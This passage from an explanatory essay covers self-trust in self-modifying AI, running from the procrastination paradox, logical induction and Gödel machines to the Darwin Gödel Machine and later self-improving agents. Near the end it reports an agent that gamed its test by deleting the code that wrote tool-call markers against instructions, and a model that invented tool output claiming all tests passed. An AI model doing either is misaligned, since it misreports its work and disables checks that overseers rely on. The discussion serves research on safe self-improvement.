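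The oracle needs a program Bᵢ that reports whether agent i or a later agent presses. Bᵢ can't run all the agents in turn, because it would never halt if none of them pressed, and the oracle's answers about such programs aren't guaranteed to be correct. Taylor's Bᵢ instead uses the oracle to return 1 with the probability that agent i presses or Bᵢ₊₁ returns 1. It flips a fair coin until the first heads, and after each tails it narrows the range in which that probability lies. It needs two flips on average and halts with probability 1, even though it depends on Bᵢ₊₁, which depends on Bᵢ₊₂, and so on.

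A short argument shows what the oracle can forecast.

1. Suppose bᵢ is below 1, so that a press from agent i on is less than certain.
2. A press from agent i+1 on is no more likely, so bᵢ₊₁ is below 1 too.
3. Agent i therefore has to press, which makes bᵢ equal to 1 and contradicts the first step.

So bᵢ is 1 for every agent. But once the forecast is 1, each agent is free to press or wait, with any probability. These outcomes are all consistent:

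| What the agents do | The oracle's forecast | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent presses | A press is certain | The first agent presses |
| Every agent presses with probability ½ | A press is certain | Someone presses, usually within a few steps |
| Only agent 7 presses | A press is certain | The button stays up for six steps, and agent 7 presses it |
| Every agent waits | A press is certain | Nobody ever presses |

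The last row is the procrastination paradox. Pressing is allowed but not guaranteed. The oracle is right about the programs, since Bᵢ does return 1. But Bᵢ returns 1 only because the oracle predicts that Bᵢ₊₁ will, and so on forever, so its output no longer depends on whether the button is ever pressed. The base case is missing again, even though no proofs are involved.

Breaking ties in favour of pressing works for the original button, but it fails after a small change to the problem. Suppose that whoever presses earns only 0.9 for the whole series, where the highest possible utility is 1. The oracle can then forecast a payoff of 0.95 for every agent. Each agent strictly prefers waiting, worth 0.95, to pressing, worth 0.9, so there is no tie to break. Because every agent waits, each one's payoff equals the next one's, so the forecasts are consistent with each other even though no agent ever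 earns anything.

Fallenstein suggested limiting the agents to goals on which sufficiently late actions have little effect, such as goals that discount the future. With the original button, waiting is then worth less than pressing, so the oracle has to make each agent press.

### Pressing by accident

Real agents make mistakes, and one could argue that mistakes break the deadlock. Suppose that each agent means to wait but presses by accident with probability 1%. The chance that someone presses within 500 steps is

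1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

On average, the first press comes at step 100, and in an endless series it comes eventually with probability 1.

The accidents repair the forecast. Let xᵢ be the probability, according to the oracle, that nobody presses from agent i on. With the accidents, xᵢ is at most 0.99 · xᵢ₊₁, which is at most 0.99² · xᵢ₊₂, and so on. Only xᵢ = 0 satisfies this for every number of steps, so the oracle predicts that someone will press, and this is now true. The forecast also improves in the changed problem. A forecast of 0.95 would have to include a 1% chance of an accidental press worth 0.9, which would pull it towards 0.9 and make it inconsistent. The only consistent forecast is 0.9, which is the payoff the agents get.

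But the agents' decisions need not improve. In the original problem they are still certain of a later press, so they may still choose to wait every time, and the button is pressed only when one of them slips. The slips also have to keep happening at a steady rate. If the chance of a slip starts at 1% and halves at each step, the chances add up to only 2%, and the button is probably never pressed.

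Pressing a single button is also unusually easy to do by accident. Suppose that a slip makes the agent take one of a hundred actions at random, and that the goal needs ten particular actions in a row. A given run of ten steps then achieves the goal by accident with probability 10⁻⁴⁰. Because slips bypass the verifier, the chance that the agent takes at least one unchecked action over 500 steps is still 99.3%, and for the agent with two registers that action might be writing 3 and 5.

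A more careful version builds the randomness into the choice itself. The agent takes action a with probability proportional to

p(a) · e^(α · EU(a)),

where p(a) is a starting weight and α sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. Its defenders argue that since a successor might fail to press, an agent does better to press at some point. But in an endless series without discounting, a successor that fails has a successor of its own, so occasional failures cost nothing. If waiting and pressing are both worth 1, the two exponentials are equal and cancel, which leaves a probability of p(press) however large α is. With a starting weight of 1%, this is the accident-prone agent again. The method also requires the agent to do all its successor's computing, so it doesn't meet the Vingean principle.

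### What logical induction proves about later beliefs

An agent could not run either the coherent P or the oracle as a program. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a program that an agent could run in principle, though very slowly. This program, a logical inductor, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day. Its defining property is that if the probabilities are treated as market prices, no efficient trading strategy can make an unlimited profit while risking a limited amount. For a digit of π too distant to calculate, the inductor learns to give "this digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%, until it has had time to compute the digit.

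The inductor can also estimate what it will believe later. On day n, its probability for a statement is approximately the probability it expects, on average, to give on a later day f(n). If it expected to be more confident later, it would already be more confident now. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states that logical inductors don't expect their future beliefs, "on net", to be wrong in any particular direction.

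A second theorem is closer to trust. Roughly, if the inductor supposes that it will later give φ a probability above p, its current probability for φ under that supposition is at least about p. This resembles the trust schema, with "I will believe φ" in place of "φ is provable". The theorem's precision is limited because it measures "above p" with a score that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later probability moves from p to p + δ, rather than with a sharp cutoff.

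The gradual score is necessary because of sentences like "On day f(n), you will assign me less than 30%". This sentence is false if the later probability is 30% or more, but exact trust would require the inductor to assign it at least 30% on that very supposition. With the gradual score, if δ is 1 percentage point and the later probability is 30.01%, the score is only 0.01. The theorem then requires at most 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003, which its error term can absorb. This requirement shrinks towards zero as the later probability approaches 30%.

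The inductor also learns to trust the theory it draws on. If the theory is consistent, then for any computable f, the inductor's probability that the theory has no proof of a contradiction in at most f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n grows. This result covers only proofs up to a stated length, but it is more than a proof-based agent can conclude about all proofs at once.

In all these results, the errors shrink towards zero as the days pass, but the theorems don't bound the error on the day when an agent has to decide about a rewrite. Agreement between present and expected future beliefs doesn't solve the button problem either. If an agent today gives a 99% probability to the button eventually being pressed, and expects to give 99% tomorrow and every day after, its beliefs agree perfectly even if nobody ever presses the button.

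Experience may not correct such an agent. *Logical Induction* proves that the inductor's errors average out to zero when it can learn how each of its earlier predictions turned out before making the next, but only for statements that the theory eventually proves or refutes. The theory may never prove or refute "someone will press eventually."

Even when every statement gets an answer, a record of past predictions can mislead. *Logical Induction* gives the example of statements that come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The statements in each group are all true if some distant digit of π is even, and all false if it is odd. The right probability for each statement is 50%. But the group of 1,000 makes up 90% of the statements so far, so after it the 50% predictions look badly wrong. A parent that judged a successor by such a record would reject a good reasoner.

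### From beliefs to actions and successors

An agent that trusts its later beliefs may still choose badly. A reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gave an example using the sentence "You assign me less than 10%", which must be assigned a probability of exactly 10%. Action A pays $10 if the sentence is false and nothing if it is true, so its expected value is $9. Action B pays $5. If the agent judges each action by the payoff it would expect on learning that it had taken that action, it will take B under some coherent P that satisfies the reflection principle. The agent is certain that it won't take A, and the principle doesn't constrain its beliefs conditional on an event with probability 0. It may therefore believe that if it took A, the sentence would probably be true and A would be worth less than $5, and it never tests this belief because it never takes A. Fallenstein had run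 into a similar problem and proposed calculating the value of each action without treating the choice as evidence, which values A at $9.

The self-trust theorem for logical induction also covers only the same program on later days. It doesn't apply to a successor with a different design, and it doesn't show that the later program will act well on its beliefs. The theorem about rewriting by Demski and his colleagues doesn't show this either, because it assumes that the agent already judges its future choices well.

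Reflective oracles are still used for reasoning about other agents. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives every player's program access to the same oracle, so that players can reason about each other's strategies without an infinite regress. The button agents can already consult a shared oracle about what the later agents will do, but this does not prevent them from waiting forever.

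## Gödel machines and later self-improving programs

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), which predates the suggester-verifier agent, describes the best-known design for a program that rewrites itself only after a proof. The program may replace any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the replacement is worth more than carrying on unchanged. Most later programs that rewrite themselves use tests instead of proofs.

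### How a Gödel machine rewrites itself

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. One interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, whatever its builders know about the environment, and a utility function u, usually the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime. The machine can hold a full description of itself without circularity because a program can print its own text.

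The searcher works by running small programs called proof techniques. A proof technique can read the machine's memory, and it has six special instructions. It can add an axiom to the proof, apply a rule of logic to two earlier lines, or delete a line to save space. It can record what some part of memory now contains, so the machine doesn't have to derive what it can simply look up. It can name a program that might replace the present one. Finally, it can ask for a check of whether the last line of the proof is the target theorem:

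u(switch to the new program at time t) > u(keep running the old program at time t).

If it is, and t hasn't passed yet, the machine switches to the new program. Only these instructions can add a line to the proof, so the proof never contains an invalid line.

Schmidhuber starts the machine with a simple proof searcher. Each proof technique has a probability, with shorter ones more likely. In phase i, the searcher runs every technique whose probability is at least 2⁻ⁱ and gives each one 2ⁱ steps multiplied by its probability. A technique with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, that needs 1,000 steps will therefore finish in phase 30, when it gets 1,024. By then the searcher may have used about two billion steps. If a harder problem takes the same technique ten times as long, the whole search also takes roughly ten times as long. This growth rate is optimal, but the constant factor of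 a million or more makes the search very slow. Schmidhuber hoped the machine would prove that replacing this searcher with a faster one was worthwhile.

### The claim of global optimality

A program that accepts the first improvement it finds might miss a better one. Schmidhuber argues that a Gödel machine avoids this, because the right side of the target theorem includes the value of everything the machine would find if it kept searching.

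Suppose the machine has 100 hours left and earns 10 units of reward an hour. It considers a rewrite that earns 12 an hour but deletes the proof searcher. If it kept searching, in 10 hours it would find a rewrite that earns 50 an hour. Switching now is worth 1,200, while continuing is worth 10 × 10 + 90 × 50 = 4,600, so the target theorem is false and a sound theory can't prove it. A version of the first rewrite that leaves the searcher running is worth 10 × 12 + 90 × 50 = 4,620, so the target theorem for that version is true.

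Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal, in the sense that it is worth more than waiting for the searcher to find something else. He uses the same reasoning to answer people who ask what stops a later rewrite from doing damage. The utility of a rewrite counts everything that follows from it, so a proof of the target theorem already takes later rewrites into account. Likewise, the machine can adopt a new utility function only if it proves that doing so is better according to the old one.

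His theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent. Like the guarantee for a suggester-verifier agent, it actually needs them to be sound.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. Schmidhuber accepts that in some environments no target theorem has a proof, and that a machine with limited time will miss improvements whose proofs are too long. He replies that people can't do much either when a rewrite can't be proved useful. This reply is hard to accept, since engineers improve software all the time without proving that their changes help.

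### Two difficulties for the machine

Fallenstein and Soares point out that a Gödel machine is essentially a suggester-verifier agent with an unusual fallback. Its proof techniques act as the suggester, and its fixed rules for extending a proof act as the verifier. Its fallback is to remain a Gödel machine, which has the same fallback, and so on.

The advantage of this fallback is that a Gödel machine has to compare each plan with whatever it might find later, whereas a meliorizing agent may settle for the first small improvement, as in the asteroid example. But to make that comparison, the Gödel machine has to reason about its own future decisions, which depend on proofs it hasn't seen.

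Consider a change that seems obviously good. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the short time the change takes. Suppose the present searcher would find some rewrite X after 100 hours, and the faster one would find it after 50. The change brings X forward by 50 hours, so it gains

50 × (hourly reward under X − hourly reward now).

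This is positive only if X really is an improvement. The machine doesn't know which rewrite X will be, only that X will come with a proof in the machine's own theory. The Löbian obstacle therefore blocks even a switch to a faster search for the same proofs, unless the machine can work out in advance what the search will find.

Yudkowsky had raised much the same objection on a mailing list in *A difficulty with AI reflectivity* (2004). He argued that to adopt a new proof checker, the machine must prove that whatever the checker accepts is true. Ben Goertzel replied that it should be enough to prove that anything the new checker accepts is either true or something the old checker would have accepted. Wei Dai also thought that the new program only had to prove the same theorems faster, and that the builders could choose axioms under which a proof of this would justify the switch.

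An ordinary theory can often prove that two checkers accept the same proofs, because that is a fact about two programs. But the target theorem is about utility, so Wei Dai's proposal amounts to a special standard for changes to the checker and has the same weakness as any separate rule for rewrites.

The other difficulty arises even when the new program doesn't use proofs. Suppose the machine has 100 steps left, earns nothing while it searches, and could earn at most 1 per step. It considers switching to a simple program that earns 0.9 per step, for a total of 90. To justify the switch, it has to prove that continuing to search is worth less than 90.

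The machine's theory can't prove its own consistency, so the machine can't rule out that the theory is inconsistent. If it is, the verifier might accept any rewrite at the next step, given a proof that exploits the contradiction. The suggester might offer such a proof for the best possible program, which would earn 99 in the remaining steps. The machine therefore can't show that the 90 it would get from a good rewrite now is more than it would get by staying as it is, so it rejects the rewrite.

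Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed target theorem with ≥ in place of >. This allows ties, but it doesn't help here, because the machine also can't prove that 90 is at least as much as it would get by continuing.

Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the verifier can't prove any action strictly better than the fallback. This seems too broad when waiting loses reward. A program that earns the full 1 per step from now on is worth 100, while continuing is worth at most 99, whatever the later machine accepts. In one of Schmidhuber's own examples, the machine begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing, in a world where repeatedly pressing a lever gives the highest possible reward. A short proof shows that it should abandon the set-up and press the lever. Fallenstein and Soares's argument is much more damaging for ordinary improvements, which are better than the present program but fall short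 of the best possible one.

The paper on Gödel machines appeared years before this criticism, so it contains no direct reply. Schmidhuber does remark that machines that reason with probabilities avoid some consistency problems, since an uncertain prediction doesn't contradict the observation that it failed. That helps with wrong predictions about the world, but it doesn't give the machine a reason to believe its own future proofs.

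### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Before proposing the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber built self-modifying learners that tested their changes. His "success-story algorithm" undid any change that the learner's record of rewards did not support. He saw that if a policy's value depends on a whole lifetime of rewards, testing it takes a lifetime, so the learner can test only one policy.

Programming tasks are much easier to test because they are short and a computer can run them repeatedly on copies of an agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used them in *Darwin Gödel Machine* to build a system that rewrites itself, as a Gödel machine does, but without requiring proofs. They considered it impossible in practice to prove most changes to an AI system beneficial. For example, a new testing tool may help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on the language model each uses.

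The system starts with a single coding agent, which has a fixed language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then repeats four steps.

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring.
2. The parent examines the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and writes it into a copy of its own code.
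3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks, starting with ten and moving to larger sets if the agent does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

A Gödel machine would reject a step that made things worse unless it could prove that the step would improve things later. Here the archive keeps such steps available. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, scored lower than their parents.

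After 80 rounds, the best agents did much better than the initial agent. Polyglot, the other benchmark, has tasks in several programming languages.

| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, tasks used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the new model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
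| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the new model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, with the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The second and third rows show why the choice of test matters. The gain on Polyglot was 24 points on the 50 tasks used in the search and 16.5 on the full benchmark. One should expect some shrinkage after picking the highest of many noisy scores. But most of the gain remained, and the improvements also carried over to other models, so the agents had not merely learned the peculiarities of the tests.

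The changes were ordinary engineering. The agents learned to replace specific pieces of text instead of rewriting the whole file, and to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best. Two comparison systems did worse, one in which the original agent made all the modifications and one that kept no archive. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

Without proofs, these programs lose the Gödel machine's guarantee that, if its axioms are true, each rewrite is better than carrying on with the current code. A test result shows only that an agent solved certain tasks on certain runs. Zhang and colleagues also assume that an agent that gets better at the benchmark gets better at modifying itself, which is plausible for coding.

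In return, the Löbian obstacle never comes up, because no agent has to prove anything about its offspring or believe a proof it hasn't seen. The loop that selects parents and runs the tests is outside the agents, and they can't edit it, so it can test the hundredth agent in the same way as the first without any chain of trust from one agent to the next.

### An agent that removed the evidence

Zhang and colleagues also report a case in which an agent gamed the test. They had noticed that when its input was very long, their language model sometimes wrote a tool command and an invented result as plain text, including a report that all tests had passed, without running anything. They asked the system to fix this.

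Scoring relied on special markers that were added to the record whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points. One agent legitimately reached 1.67 through a series of changes that detected invented tool calls and tried ways of handling them. Another reached 2.0 after two modifications by deleting the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the detector could no longer find invented tool calls.

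The system had hidden the detector's code from the agents while they modified themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that such gaming happened more often when they didn't hide the code.

Requiring a proof would not by itself have prevented this. The agent did score 2.0, so "the new version scores higher than the old one" was true, and a valid proof of it would have justified the change. A proof would have helped only if the target theorem had referred to the fault itself, or at least to the markers.

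### Later systems and evaluators that change

Several later systems changed the parts that Zhang and colleagues had kept simple. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, an agent's score depends on how well its descendants do. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this measure as an approximation of the Gödel-machine ideal. Like Schmidhuber's utility function, the score counts what a change makes possible later, but its evidence comes from testing the descendants. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents lets the system edit the procedure by which it modifies itself.

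A fixed test still limits these programs, because the search cannot use it to choose between agents that score equally well. In 2026 Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues introduced the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators improve along with the agents. An evaluator may itself be an agent, such as a program that reviews scientific papers.

The system replaces its evaluators only at checkpoints, because a rising score would mean little if the standard could change at any moment. At each checkpoint, it compares the current evaluator with its challengers on a set of real examples with known answers. It uses a cautious estimate of each one's accuracy so that a challenger doesn't win by luck on a few examples. After a replacement, the system erases every score the old evaluator gave. Each gap between checkpoints is twice as long as the last, which limits the amount of rescoring.

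On coding tasks, the new system reached a higher pass rate than the best earlier method, which used 1.35 to 1.72 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Adding a reviewer that needed little compute helped even though the tasks already had proper tests. A panel of four automatic reviewers accepted 21.8 per cent of the scientific papers from the baseline system and 38.8 per cent of those from the new one when both used similar amounts of compute for search. A much longer search raised this only to 40.5 per cent.

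These acceptance rates are weak evidence of how good the papers were. One reviewer accepted 5 per cent of the best writer's papers, and another accepted 86 per cent. Iacob and colleagues found that automatic reviewers accepted machine-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones, and therefore rewarded new reviewers for catching the machine-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* describes the work as preliminary.

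The set of known answers now plays the role that soundness plays for a proof-based agent. A new evaluator can't be accepted just by approving itself, because the examples come from outside the system. But it can be tested only on what those examples measure, as Iacob and colleagues acknowledge. An evaluator could do better on every example and still misjudge a new kind of work, which is where a stronger agent is most likely to need evaluation.

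### Proofs from untrusted programs

While these systems did without proofs, other programs became much better at finding them. People often asked Schmidhuber whether formal proof search could work at all, since programs couldn't prove anything difficult without human help at the crucial points. In 2013, proofs about large software systems still needed human guidance.

Language models have changed this considerably. Lean is a programming language in which a small trusted program checks each step of a proof. Nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof, so Lean allows the division of labour that the suggester-verifier design calls for. ByteDance reported that its Seed-Prover, which writes Lean proofs, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with the help of a separate geometry program.

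Without a formal checker, a person or another program has to judge whether an argument is correct. The Red Queen system also wrote proofs for Olympiad problems, which graders marked from 0 to 7. Its best prover averaged 4.33, compared with 4.07 for a hand-designed prover. But it earned full marks on 48.3 per cent of its attempts, compared with 55 per cent for the hand-designed one. A verifier that accepted only complete proofs would therefore accept a smaller share of the Red Queen prover's attempts, despite their higher average score.

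Progress has been less even in proving things about programs than in proving mathematical theorems. In the 2025 benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, language models produced a program with a valid proof for 27 per cent of the tasks in Lean, 44 per cent in Verus (a checker for Rust), and 82 per cent in Dafny. The sets of tasks differed, so these figures rank the languages only roughly, and newer models may well do better. Every task also came with a formal specification, which would be the hardest part for a self-improving agent to obtain.

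### What a proof requirement would cost

A verifier that demanded proofs of overall benefit would probably have rejected nearly everything that improved the Darwin Gödel Machine, however good the suggester was at finding useful changes. Nobody knows how to prove that a language model will solve more problems if it can edit single lines or try again after a failure, because that depends on how the model behaves, which people find out by running it. With such a verifier, the machine's score on SWE-bench would have stayed at about 20 per cent instead of reaching 50.

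The loss would be much smaller for changes with an exact specification. If an agent replaces a sorting routine with a faster one, it can try to prove that both give the same output, and the figures for Dafny suggest that a language model can often do this for small programs. Better provers reduce the number of good changes that a verifier rejects for lack of a proof, but they don't help when nobody can state a change's benefit precisely.

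A builder could therefore require proofs of a few properties and use tests for everything else. In the case of the deleted markers, the agent could have been free to change its tools and working methods as long as it proved that every real tool call still left a marker. That would have blocked the cheat without requiring a theory of how the language model behaves. Keeping the code that writes the markers out of the agent's reach would have been simpler. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest, on a larger scale, having a part of the system that the agent can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.
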